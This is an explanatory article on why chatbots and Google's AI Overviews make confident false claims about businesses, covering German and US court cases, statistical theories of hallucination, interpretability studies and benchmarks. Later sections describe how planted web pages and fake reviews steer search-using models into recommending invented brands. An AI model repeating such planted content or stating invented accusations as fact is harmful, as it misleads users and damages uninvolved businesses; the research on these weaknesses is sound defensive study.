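# Confident false claims by chatbots about real businesses, products and people

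## What counts as a chatbot's false claim about a third party?

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. People use chatbots to find out about other people and businesses, such as whether a contractor has a good record, when a shop opens or what a product costs. Many now get such answers without opening a chatbot, because Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its results for many searches.

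Some chatbot answers contain a hallucination, a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. The statement may be about the user or the company that runs the chatbot, but it is often about a third party, meaning any other person or business.

### One bakery, several kinds of error

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether Tern Street Bakery, a fictional business, is safe for a child with a nut allergy. The chatbot answers that the city fined the bakery in 2024 for leaving nuts off its labels, but the city has never fined it. This is a false accusation, meaning a false claim that a third party did something wrong, such as fraud or a crime.

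Someone else asks the chatbot about opening hours and reads that the bakery is closed on Saturdays, which are actually its busiest day. This is a false description, meaning a false claim about features, prices, offers, contact details or status that doesn't allege wrongdoing. It sounds milder than a false claim that the bakery was fined, but it could easily cost the bakery more.

Conflation is attaching facts about one person or business to another. For example, a supplier asks whether Tern Street Bakery pays its bills, and the chatbot replies that it filed for bankruptcy last spring, when it was a bakery of the same name in another city that did. The term describes how an answer went wrong, not what it alleges, so a conflation can also be a false accusation. If the other bakery had poisoned its customers, the same mix-up would falsely accuse this one of poisoning.

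In LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich regional court, two German publishing companies complained that an AI Overview linked them to scams and "subscription traps". They said Google's system had mixed in facts about unrelated companies. Later versions of the Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that was the subject of similar complaints.

### Unwelcome truths, opinions and leading questions

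A statement is not false just because a business dislikes it. If the city really had fined the bakery, a chatbot that reported the fine would be helping the parent, and suppressing it would protect the bakery while putting the child at risk. But if the fine was $50 in 2014 and the chatbot reports it as $50,000 in 2024, the claim is false even though the bakery was fined.

Opinions are harder to sort. No fact could settle whether the bakery's sourdough is bland, but "reviewers call the sourdough bland" is a factual claim about reviewers that anyone can check. Most readers will take "the bakery cheats its customers" to mean that cheating took place, though it may look like an opinion. Courts distinguish fact from opinion using their own tests, which vary by country.

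Summaries of customer reviews are borderline. In the Munich case, Google pointed to review sites and forums where customers complained that the publishers never delivered paid-for subscriptions, gave unfriendly service and sent unjustified payment reminders. If all those reviews were genuine, they would support a sentence such as "some customers report undelivered subscriptions", but not a claim that the publishers had ties to somebody else's company. Because the same Overview can contain both fair summary and invention, each claim has to be judged separately. The Munich judges did this, barring most of the claims on the publishers' list and declining to bar two.

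The user's question also matters. If a user asks for a comic story in which the bakery poisons the mayor, the result is fiction, and nobody takes it for fact. But if a user asks "Why did the city fine Tern Street Bakery?" when there was no fine, a chatbot that supplies a reason has made a false claim, even if the user deserves some of the blame for asking a leading question. AI companies do point to the user's role. *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a New York Times report reprinted by Malaysia's The Star, quotes a Google spokesman on one lawsuit: "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading."

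That is true, but it does not apply to every question that looks loaded. The Munich publishers found the offending text by searching for a company name and the German word for "scam". Nobody in the case disputed that Google's autocomplete suggested that search to people who typed in the name.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Every chatbot uses a language model, a program that predicts text. To train one, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that really came next a little more probable. Further training then teaches the model to answer questions politely and at a useful length.

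To answer a user, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose Tern Street Bakery opens at 9 a.m., and the answer so far reads "Tern Street Bakery opens at". The training data may have mentioned this bakery once or never, but it mentioned thousands of others. The model might give "7" a probability of 45%, "8" 30% and "6" 15%. The software picks "7", and the chatbot gives the wrong opening time in the same even tone it would use to name the capital of France.

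The model writes about the bakery without looking it up. As TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains, a model assembles its text from learned probabilities of word sequences, and prediction by itself includes no check on whether the result is true. The grammar and spelling are usually perfect either way, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it states a learned fact or a likely-sounding guess.

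Many systems therefore add retrieval. The system turns the question into one or more searches, usually of the web, and adds passages from the documents it finds to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer, often with links. AI Overviews work roughly this way. The Munich judgment describes a summary whose individual passages carry a link symbol that opens a box of related search results when clicked.

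Retrieval makes a correct answer much more likely when the bakery's own website is among the pages retrieved. Even with those pages to draw on, the model still produces its answer by predicting words. According to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs about the Munich case, the court took the view that an Overview can produce "assertions found nowhere in the cited pages".

An answer is grounded when the sources it cites support it, but a grounded answer can still be false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is adherence to the material the model received. If a chatbot finds a three-year-old listing and repeats its outdated opening hours exactly, the answer is faithful and grounded but wrong. An answer can also be true but ungrounded, for example when the chatbot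 gives the right hours but links to a page about a different shop. The bakery mostly cares about factuality, but a developer can test faithfulness more easily because that only requires comparing the answer with the pages the chatbot received.

Hallucination also has a formal definition, which Cossio takes from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let *f* be a function that gives the one correct output for every possible input *s*, and let *h*[*i*] be the model after training stage *i*. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage, *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*) for at least one input *s*. The paper proves that every computable model hallucinates with respect to some *f*.

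The proof concerns whether errors exist, not how often they occur, and its definition of hallucination doesn't fit the bakery's problem well. If a chatbot is asked about the bakery's fines, the definition would count both "I don't know" and an invented fine as hallucinations, because neither is the correct output. But "I don't know" is far less harmful to the bakery.

A chatbot abstains when it declines to give a factual answer because the model lacks enough information, for example by replying "I don't know." An abstention can also be partial. A chatbot might give a bakery's address from the bakery's website and add that it found no reliable information about inspections.

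### When the chatbot belongs to the company it describes

Some of the clearest rulings on chatbot errors involve no third party, because a company's chatbot misinformed that company's own customers. The sums can be tiny. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) reports that a chatbot run by the Swiss provider GoMo led to a wrong bill, and that GoMo had to pay back 44 francs after weeks of argument.

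A German case from the same year set out the reasoning in much more detail. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the two managing directors, doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. In response to two more questions, it also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

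The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the law against misleading commercial practices. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for it on every point, in a judgment the association has published. Courts at this level mostly hear appeals, but Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that a German statute sends such consumer-protection suits to them directly, so Hamm was the first court to hear the case.

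Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody at the company had decided on the answers. It added that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, which both sides agreed contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications. The court instead treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to talk to customers, and held that the company had enough control over it to be responsible for the output as its own conduct.

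The best evidence was Aesthetify's response to the association's warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, then had it reworked with an instruction to reply neutrally to questions about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court reasoned that if these changes were easy to make after the letter, it had been reasonable to expect them before launch.

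The judges also rejected the claim that consumers know chatbots can be wrong and therefore check their answers. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. They did not decide whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions in this case were neutral.

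The ruling was not final in June 2026. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) and Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, record that the court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case as already on appeal in mid-June. It also compares the case with a 2024 Canadian decision that likewise refused to treat a company's chatbot as separate from the company.

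### Why an outsider's position is different

The Hamm court's reasoning depends on control, which a third party lacks. Aesthetify chose to have a chatbot, hired a firm to build it, set its instructions and could turn it off the day a complaint arrived. Eckert, writing about Swiss companies, lists the corresponding duties as selecting the tool carefully, organising its use and monitoring its output. Tern Street Bakery can do none of this with a technology company's chatbot, which it did not choose and whose instructions it cannot edit.

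Unlike a typical chatbot user, the bakery accepted no terms of service and saw no notice that the answers may contain mistakes. How much such a notice should excuse is debatable, but it at least reaches the person who is about to rely on the answer. It helps the bakery only if that person acts on it, and they have little reason to. A parent who has just read about hidden nuts could spend ten minutes searching the city's records, but it is easier to walk to the next bakery.

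The bakery's owner usually doesn't see the answer. The subject of a false newspaper story can read it, but a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, and the next person to ask may get different wording or a correct reply. The owner could test the chatbot, find nothing wrong and still be losing customers.

Third parties tend to learn about a false claim from its consequences. According to The Star, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024 and asked the former customers why. The customers said that Google searches had told them the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River has since sued Google for defamation. It found out about the claim because these customers had signed contracts and its staff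 asked why they cancelled. A business has no record of people who considered calling but decided against it after reading a false claim.

Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an external cost. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke dirties the washing of people who neither own the factory nor buy from it. Here the transaction is between the chatbot's operator and its user, and the bakery is the third party that is harmed.

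Suppose 1,000 people ask about the bakery in a year and 2% of them, or 20 people, read about the fine. Half of those 20 believe it and shop elsewhere, and each would have brought the bakery $150 in profit, so the bakery loses $1,500. The operator loses nothing, because the ten lost customers think the chatbot helped them. If a better check on accusations would cost the operator $400, the bakery would gladly pay for it, but it has no dealings with the operator. An operator that considers only its own finances will buy the check only if wrong answers cost it more than $400.

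The example is too simple in a few ways. Part of the $1,500 the bakery loses becomes profit for the bakery down the road, so the town as a whole loses less than Tern Street does. Operators also suffer from some errors, when users catch them and lose trust or when the victims sue. And chatbots can help businesses, as when one recommends the bakery to visitors and sends it customers for free. But a chatbot may recommend one business and invent a fine for another, and the first business's gain doesn't compensate the second for the customers it loses.

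## Why do language models invent facts about companies they barely know?

A chatbot's operator may have little financial reason to prevent errors about Tern Street Bakery, but that doesn't explain why the errors arise. These errors are easiest to understand when the model answers without a web search, so that everything it writes about a business comes from its training.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They argue that training on ordinary text makes a model guess at facts it had no chance to learn, and that the tests developers later use to compare models reward guessing.

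### From checking statements to writing them

To check the claim that Quillfeather Plumbing, another fictional firm, opened on 14 March, a program only has to label it true or false. Writing such a claim is harder, because the program must pick one date and in effect reject the 364 others. A model that cannot tell true claims about the firm from false ones will also write false ones.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality. They imagine a true-or-false test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take it. If the model gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold, that counts as answering "true", and otherwise as "false". The threshold is 1/*e*, where *e* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. When the model writes its own answers, its error rate then satisfies

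error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misclassified) − *v*/*e* − *δ*

where *v* is the largest number of acceptable replies to any question. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements really turn up in the kind of text it learned from.

*δ* is normally small after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If a model gave too much or too little weight to the statements it favours, scaling that weight down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce *δ*. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict real text very poorly and its *δ* would be large.

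### A thousand small firms

Suppose there are 1,000 small firms, and nothing about a firm helps predict its founding date, which is equally likely to be any of 365 days. The training text contains 1,000 statements of founding dates, each about a firm picked at random. On average, 368 firms never appear, 368 appear once and 264 appear more than once.

A model that memorises every date it reads, which is a generous assumption, can still do no better than give each day a probability of 1/365 for the 368 firms it never read about. If users ask about each of the 1,000 firms once, this model gets 632 right from memory, one more right by luck and 367 wrong, an error rate of 36.7%.

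The inequality gives almost the same number. For a firm missing from the training text, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It therefore misclassifies the true statements, which are half of those about missing firms and 18.4% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 36.8%. Each question has two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", so *v*/*e* is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The model is perfectly calibrated, so *δ* is zero. Subtracting both terms leaves a bound of just over 36%.

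Someone who has only the training text can't count the firms missing from it, but can use the firms that appear once to estimate how much is missing. Kalai and colleagues credit Alan Turing with the result that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next thing will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once probably has many more to find. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

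The number of facts the model saw only once indicates how much it never saw. The model doesn't necessarily get the once-seen facts wrong, and in the example it remembers all 368 of them.

The full theorem has some correction terms. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *s* the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

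error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*e* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The third term allows for luck in which facts the training text includes. With *N* = 1,000 it is more than 200 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the thousand firms, although the averages above are still correct. The term falls to about 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million.

### Which facts about a business fit the theory

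The theorem assumes that the answers follow no pattern. Founding dates and phone numbers nearly meet this assumption, but opening hours don't, because bakeries tend to open early and a guess of 7 a.m. will often be right. Accusations fit the assumption even less. Most bakeries have never been fined by the city, so a model with no information about Tern Street would do best to guess that it hasn't been either. The theory is therefore much better at explaining why a model gets an obscure firm's details wrong than why it would accuse the firm of something.

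Kalai and colleagues also assume that all the training text is true, that each fact can be worded only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training text answers. They expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

The assumption that training text is true matters to any business that is the subject of a rumour. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, has no separate notion of truth. In that version, a fact is anything that the source documents can contain. If those documents included a false rumour about the bakery, a model that repeated it would not count as hallucinating. The 2025 paper lists copied errors as a cause of false answers, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but does not analyse them formally.

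The bound applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns them into chatbots. Kalai and colleagues argue that not every model must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. Cossio concludes from the proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every model must hallucinate, but the definition of hallucination in that proof includes even the answer "I don't know".

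### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

If a base model guesses, its developer can still train it to stop, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If each wrong answer instead loses *w* points, a guess earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative when *p* is low enough.

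For the 368 firms that the model never read about, the two policies compare like this:

| Policy | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 point | False dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | about 1 | about −366 | about 367 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual grading, the model gains one point by telling users 367 false things about small firms.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than an answer with some invented details. A model that admits ignorance will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

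They propose changing the existing tests rather than adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would include a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a simpler version, with one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

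Kalai and colleagues support their argument about grading with arithmetic and a survey of tests. They did not train models under two grading schemes and compare the results, so it is unclear how much of the problem the grading causes. Developers have also made progress without waiting for the tests to change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post announcing the paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, but still does so.

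Another objection is that a model can have the relevant facts and still get the answer wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They tested eight configurations of models from four developers, all without web search. When the models had to choose between the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

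In one of their examples, a model must choose which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may still pick Einstein because its training text links him so strongly with relativity. A model may similarly confuse a small company with a famous one that has the same name. Strong associations could explain some of these errors, which counting the facts that appear only once in the training text would not predict.

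For a third party, the theory's biggest limitation is that, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. A founding date that is off by a day counts the same as an invented fraud conviction.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have looked inside models to find out what triggers this. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1. Google and Meta had trained the chat versions to decline some questions the models couldn't answer.

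A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these lists down into a large set of signals, most of which are off at any moment. They asked models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Across all four categories, they found one signal that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated the known-name signal, and an invented player called "Wilson Brown" activated the unknown-name signal.

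To test whether these signals affect the answer, the researchers altered them while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal, the model refused almost every time. When they edited the model so that it could no longer produce that signal, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Strengthening the unknown-name signal also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

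They also found part of the mechanism. To recall a fact, later parts of the model draw information from the name's position in the text. The unknown-name signal reduces how much they draw, so less information about the name reaches the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When the researchers asked it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it declined to answer. They traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" signals that seem to be on by default whenever a user asks something. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" signals, which suppress the "can't answer" signals and let the model respond.

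The researchers then switched on the known-answer signals for Michael Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same signals for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But the interventions had to be very strong to have much effect, and activating the signals for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

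The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer signals were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

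A half-familiar brand is probably risky for the same reason. Suppose the name of a regional bakery chain appears often in a model's training data, in lists of shopping-centre tenants, but its refund policy never does. The name may be familiar enough to stop the model from answering "I don't know", so it guesses the policy. It is more likely to answer "I don't know" about a completely unknown bakery, while a global chain's real policy has probably appeared in the training data many times.

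Neither team tested brands, but company accounts provide some supporting evidence. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models roughly 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges, covering 1980 to 2022. They counted an answer within 10% of the true figure as correct, an answer further off as a hallucination, and a reply without a number as neither.

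For Llama 3 70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 and the odds of a hallucination by about 1.2. For GPT-4o, the multipliers were about 2.5 and 1.1. Both odds can rise because the model gives a number more often instead of leaving the question unanswered. Greater familiarity thus brings many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. The study covered only listed companies, which publish their accounts, so it can't show what happens with a neighbourhood bakery.

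### Questions that presume the answer

The wording of a question can also lead a model to invent details. Suppose a student asks "How do I get the student discount in Tern Street Bakery's app?", and the bakery has no app. In ordinary text, instructions usually follow a question like this, so the model is likely to produce them. It may describe a menu, a verification step and a 15% discount, leaving the bakery's staff to tell the student that the offer doesn't exist.

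False premises in users' questions also help explain the accusations that the statistical theory explains poorly. A model with no information about the bakery is unlikely to mention a fine unprompted. But if a user asks why the city fined it, the accusation is already in the question, and the model only has to add a reason and an amount.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond when a question presumes that a nonexistent thing is real. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 plausible fakes, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Across six fairly small open models, 16% of replies failed to abstain when the question was whether the thing exists, compared with 33% when the question presumed it does by asking what the name means.

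For some models the gap was far larger. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, failed to abstain on 5% of questions about whether a fake event, work or place existed, but on 80% of questions about its location. Other models didn't follow the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on questions about whether these fakes existed than on questions about their dates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on roughly 30% to 35% of questions about them, however the questions were worded.

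The fake names included festivals and conferences but no companies. Still, the results are probably relevant to small businesses, because the models treated fake names much as they treated rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the correlation between abstention on fake names and on rare names was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for fake and common names.

Software offers a closer parallel to the bakery's app. Programmers often ask chatbots how to use a package, a ready-made piece of code that someone has published. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many of them about packages or features that don't exist. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, the models caught the problem 86% of the time. When it gave a correctly spelled fictional name, they invented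 code for it 94% of the time. The models responded to names that looked wrong, and an invented product name usually looks fine. Phrasing the request as routine work instead of a question raised the share of hallucinated responses by 21 percentage points.

Hallucination fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest on requests that were impossible in theory, such as one for an algorithm that breaks a proven limit. It fell only from 88% to 61% on requests involving nonexistent packages and features. This makes sense because a model can work out that an algorithm is impossible, but not whether somebody has published a package.

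A model can also invent facts about a company the user never mentioned. Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, the model that hallucinated least in their study, how to use a fictional security package called "@secure-io/sanitize". The model described the package as a Microsoft product and gave a command for installing it.

Some models invent answers to questions with false premises much more often than others. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device with 110 such questions, including some that asked for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model invented an answer to 69% of them, compared with about 26% for a comparable Gemma model, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, which left plenty of room for more caution. More caution may have a drawback, though,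 because Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most often on fake names also tended to abstain more often on real ones.

A model can make false claims even when it declines to answer a question. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer about a fake name, and 11 included false information about something related. For example, a chatbot might correctly say it knows of no Tern Street Bakery app, then recommend a rival bakery's app that doesn't exist either. Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline to answer about fake names, probably because the search finds nothing. But a search for a rare real name may return a few pages, and the model may still invent whatever they leave out.

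## Why do errors remain when the chatbot searches the web?

Searching the web usually improves a chatbot's answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave three models 500 questions about names shared by more than one person or thing. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one. The best model got 5.8% of the questions right from memory alone and 32.6% when given a few retrieved documents. The score stayed low partly because the researchers had mixed in false and irrelevant documents, which the web also contains.

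A false claim about a business can enter when the chatbot writes its search queries, gets a list of pages, chooses passages, writes the answer or adds citations. The Munich publishers' case is a useful example because the judgment reproduces two AI Overviews and compares them with the pages they cited.

### Two Overviews about one online shop

One of the two publishers runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The publishers searched for that name with the word autocomplete suggested, "Betrugsmasche" (scam). LG München I reproduces the Overview this search produced on 20 January 2026. The Overview began with "Yes" and claimed that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to subscription traps, a business called Medienverlag24 and a third company. It also claimed that the firm often changed its name to avoid being traced, and told readers to be extremely careful.

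Six days later, the same search produced a different Overview, which also began with "Yes". It now described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as" Medienverlag24 and linked it to unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people could not remember.

Both Overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business. It was the first source listed, and it did not mention the publishers at all. The court compared the other claims with their sources too:

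| Claim about the publishers | What the court found in the sources |
|---|---|
| They have ties to Medienverlag24 and a third company | No linked page made the connection |
| They often change names to avoid being traced | No linked page made this claim |
| The shop bills people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls | The claim came from the law firm's article, which was about someone else |
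| They trick customers into paid subscriptions | Reviewers complained about service and orders, not about subscribing unknowingly |
| They withhold digital content that customers have paid for | Individual reviews may have alleged this, but in other words and without proof |

The case was a request for a preliminary injunction, so the court did not hold a full trial of the facts. It treated the supposed ties as untrue because the publishers supplied a sworn statement and Google offered nothing concrete against it. The claim about names may have had some factual basis, since Google argued that forum users had complained about changes to the publisher's name and web addresses (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, English translation).

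The "Premium Gold" claim conflates two businesses. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes conflation as the way true facts become a false answer, and the law firm's article may well have been accurate about the business it described. The judgment doesn't explain why Google's system merged the two, but their names probably contributed, since both contain "Verlag", the German for publishing house, and end in 24.

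### How the question steers the search

People can get an AI-written verdict on a company without asking about scams. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For Brands & Its Reputation Management Issue* that Google now often shows Overviews when people search for a brand name, and that some are unflattering.

A loaded word in a search makes a bad result more likely. Tern Street Bakery's own website never mentions scams, so a search for "Tern Street Bakery scam" favours pages that do, including pages about other bakeries. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) studies data voids, which are subjects with little or no reliable information on the web. It explains that a loaded question can lead into a void because trustworthy sources often don't address the subject in those terms. For example, nobody would publish an article saying that Tern Street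 Bakery is not a scam unless someone had accused it of being one.

A query can also be too vague. If a supplier asks whether Tern Street Bakery pays its bills and doesn't name the city, the chatbot should find out which bakery the supplier means. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that, among models that search in several rounds, even the stronger ones often failed to notice an ambiguity or to ask a useful question about it. The mistake then carries over into every later search, so the chatbot may collect accurate information about the wrong bakery.

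### Old news and fiction

Even a good search can return only what people have published. Suppose the city opens an investigation into a bakery in March and the local paper reports it. In June the city closes the case without finding any wrongdoing, but the paper doesn't report that. A chatbot that finds the March article in December may falsely write that the bakery "is under investigation", even though the article was correct when it was published.

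MediaPost's *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign* (2026) reports that an AI Overview showed people searching for Anna Mae's Bakery a false claim that it would close on 31 July. An old notice, news about another bakery or a guess could produce such an error, and an owner who sees only the finished sentence can't easily tell which was the cause.

Chatbots may also treat satire as fact. If a humour site writes that the city has fined Tern Street Bakery for "reckless use of butter", a human reader can tell from the site's name and the surrounding headlines that the story is a joke. Retrieval may give the chatbot only the paragraph about the fine.

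Fictional websites can mislead professionals too. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a feedback loop involving unreliable AI search answers and a real company's fictional website made him think he had missed something major in his reporting for ProPublica. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company were the same as those for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

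### Pages planted for chatbots to find

Some people publish false pages to influence AI answers. In March 2026 a Chinese television programme exposed operators who posted fake reviews online and got a made-up brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes that case and tests twelve models for the same weakness. Luo and Chen saved ten real search results for each of 225 products. On some of the pages they replaced the most prominent brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then asked the models for recommendations.

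When the top three pages named the invented brand, the models recommended it 43% of the time on average (range 13% to 74%). They never recommended it in 275 trials with unaltered pages. A single altered page led the two most vulnerable models to recommend the brand 27% of the time when it was the first result, but only 1% to 4% of the time when it was further down. The first result is also the easiest one for outsiders to write. In over half of the searches, it was on a forum, blog or other site where anyone with an account can post.

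The models recommended the fake brand least often in categories where they already had good information about the real ones. They recommended it in 23% of trials for phones and computers, compared with 82% for dining, which is the closer comparison for a neighbourhood bakery. Most of the tests were in Chinese, but the categories ranked in the same order in a smaller English version.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, inserting pages that promoted a particular product or service into their search results. A single page made to look authoritative succeeded 14% of the time on average, compared with 25% for three seemingly independent pages that agreed and 37% for three that cited one another. Adding more copies of the same source made no difference, so the models were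 responding to apparent agreement between sources, which one person can fake.

Some of the same models ranked in nearly opposite order in the two experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a planted product in the test by Chen and colleagues, but it recommended the invented brand about half the time in Luo and Chen's. Gemini 3 Flash did worst in the first test, at 31%, and best in the second, at 13%. The experiments also produced conflicting results on whether a planted page's position in the search results matters. These differences may be due to the pages used. Luo and Chen changed only the brand name on real pages of many kinds, including shop listings and news sites, while Chen and colleagues inserted newly written promotional pages on subjects where models may be more cautious. A model's resistance to one kind of planted page is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

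In both experiments, the planted page was already among the search results. Guerra and colleagues also tested the steps before that, using the live web. They picked 56 topics with little reliable coverage, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Their page turned up in 31% of answers, and in 42% when it was on one of the more visible sites. The chatbots attached a warning to only 27% of the planted content they repeated, so about 22% of all answers passed it on without one. Sceptical wording in the user's question helped only slightly.

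Luo and Chen planted praise for brands, as did the other team. Neither team planted accusations against real businesses, so their results don't show whether a false accusation against Tern Street Bakery would work just as well. It might, because few other pages would contradict it.

### Choosing and cutting up passages

A model reads only a small part of what a search turns up. In an audit of brand recommendations, *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that answers had an average of 4.6 sources for GPT, 5.3 for Gemini and 9.0 for Perplexity. With so few sources, two or three pages about the wrong business can make up half the evidence.

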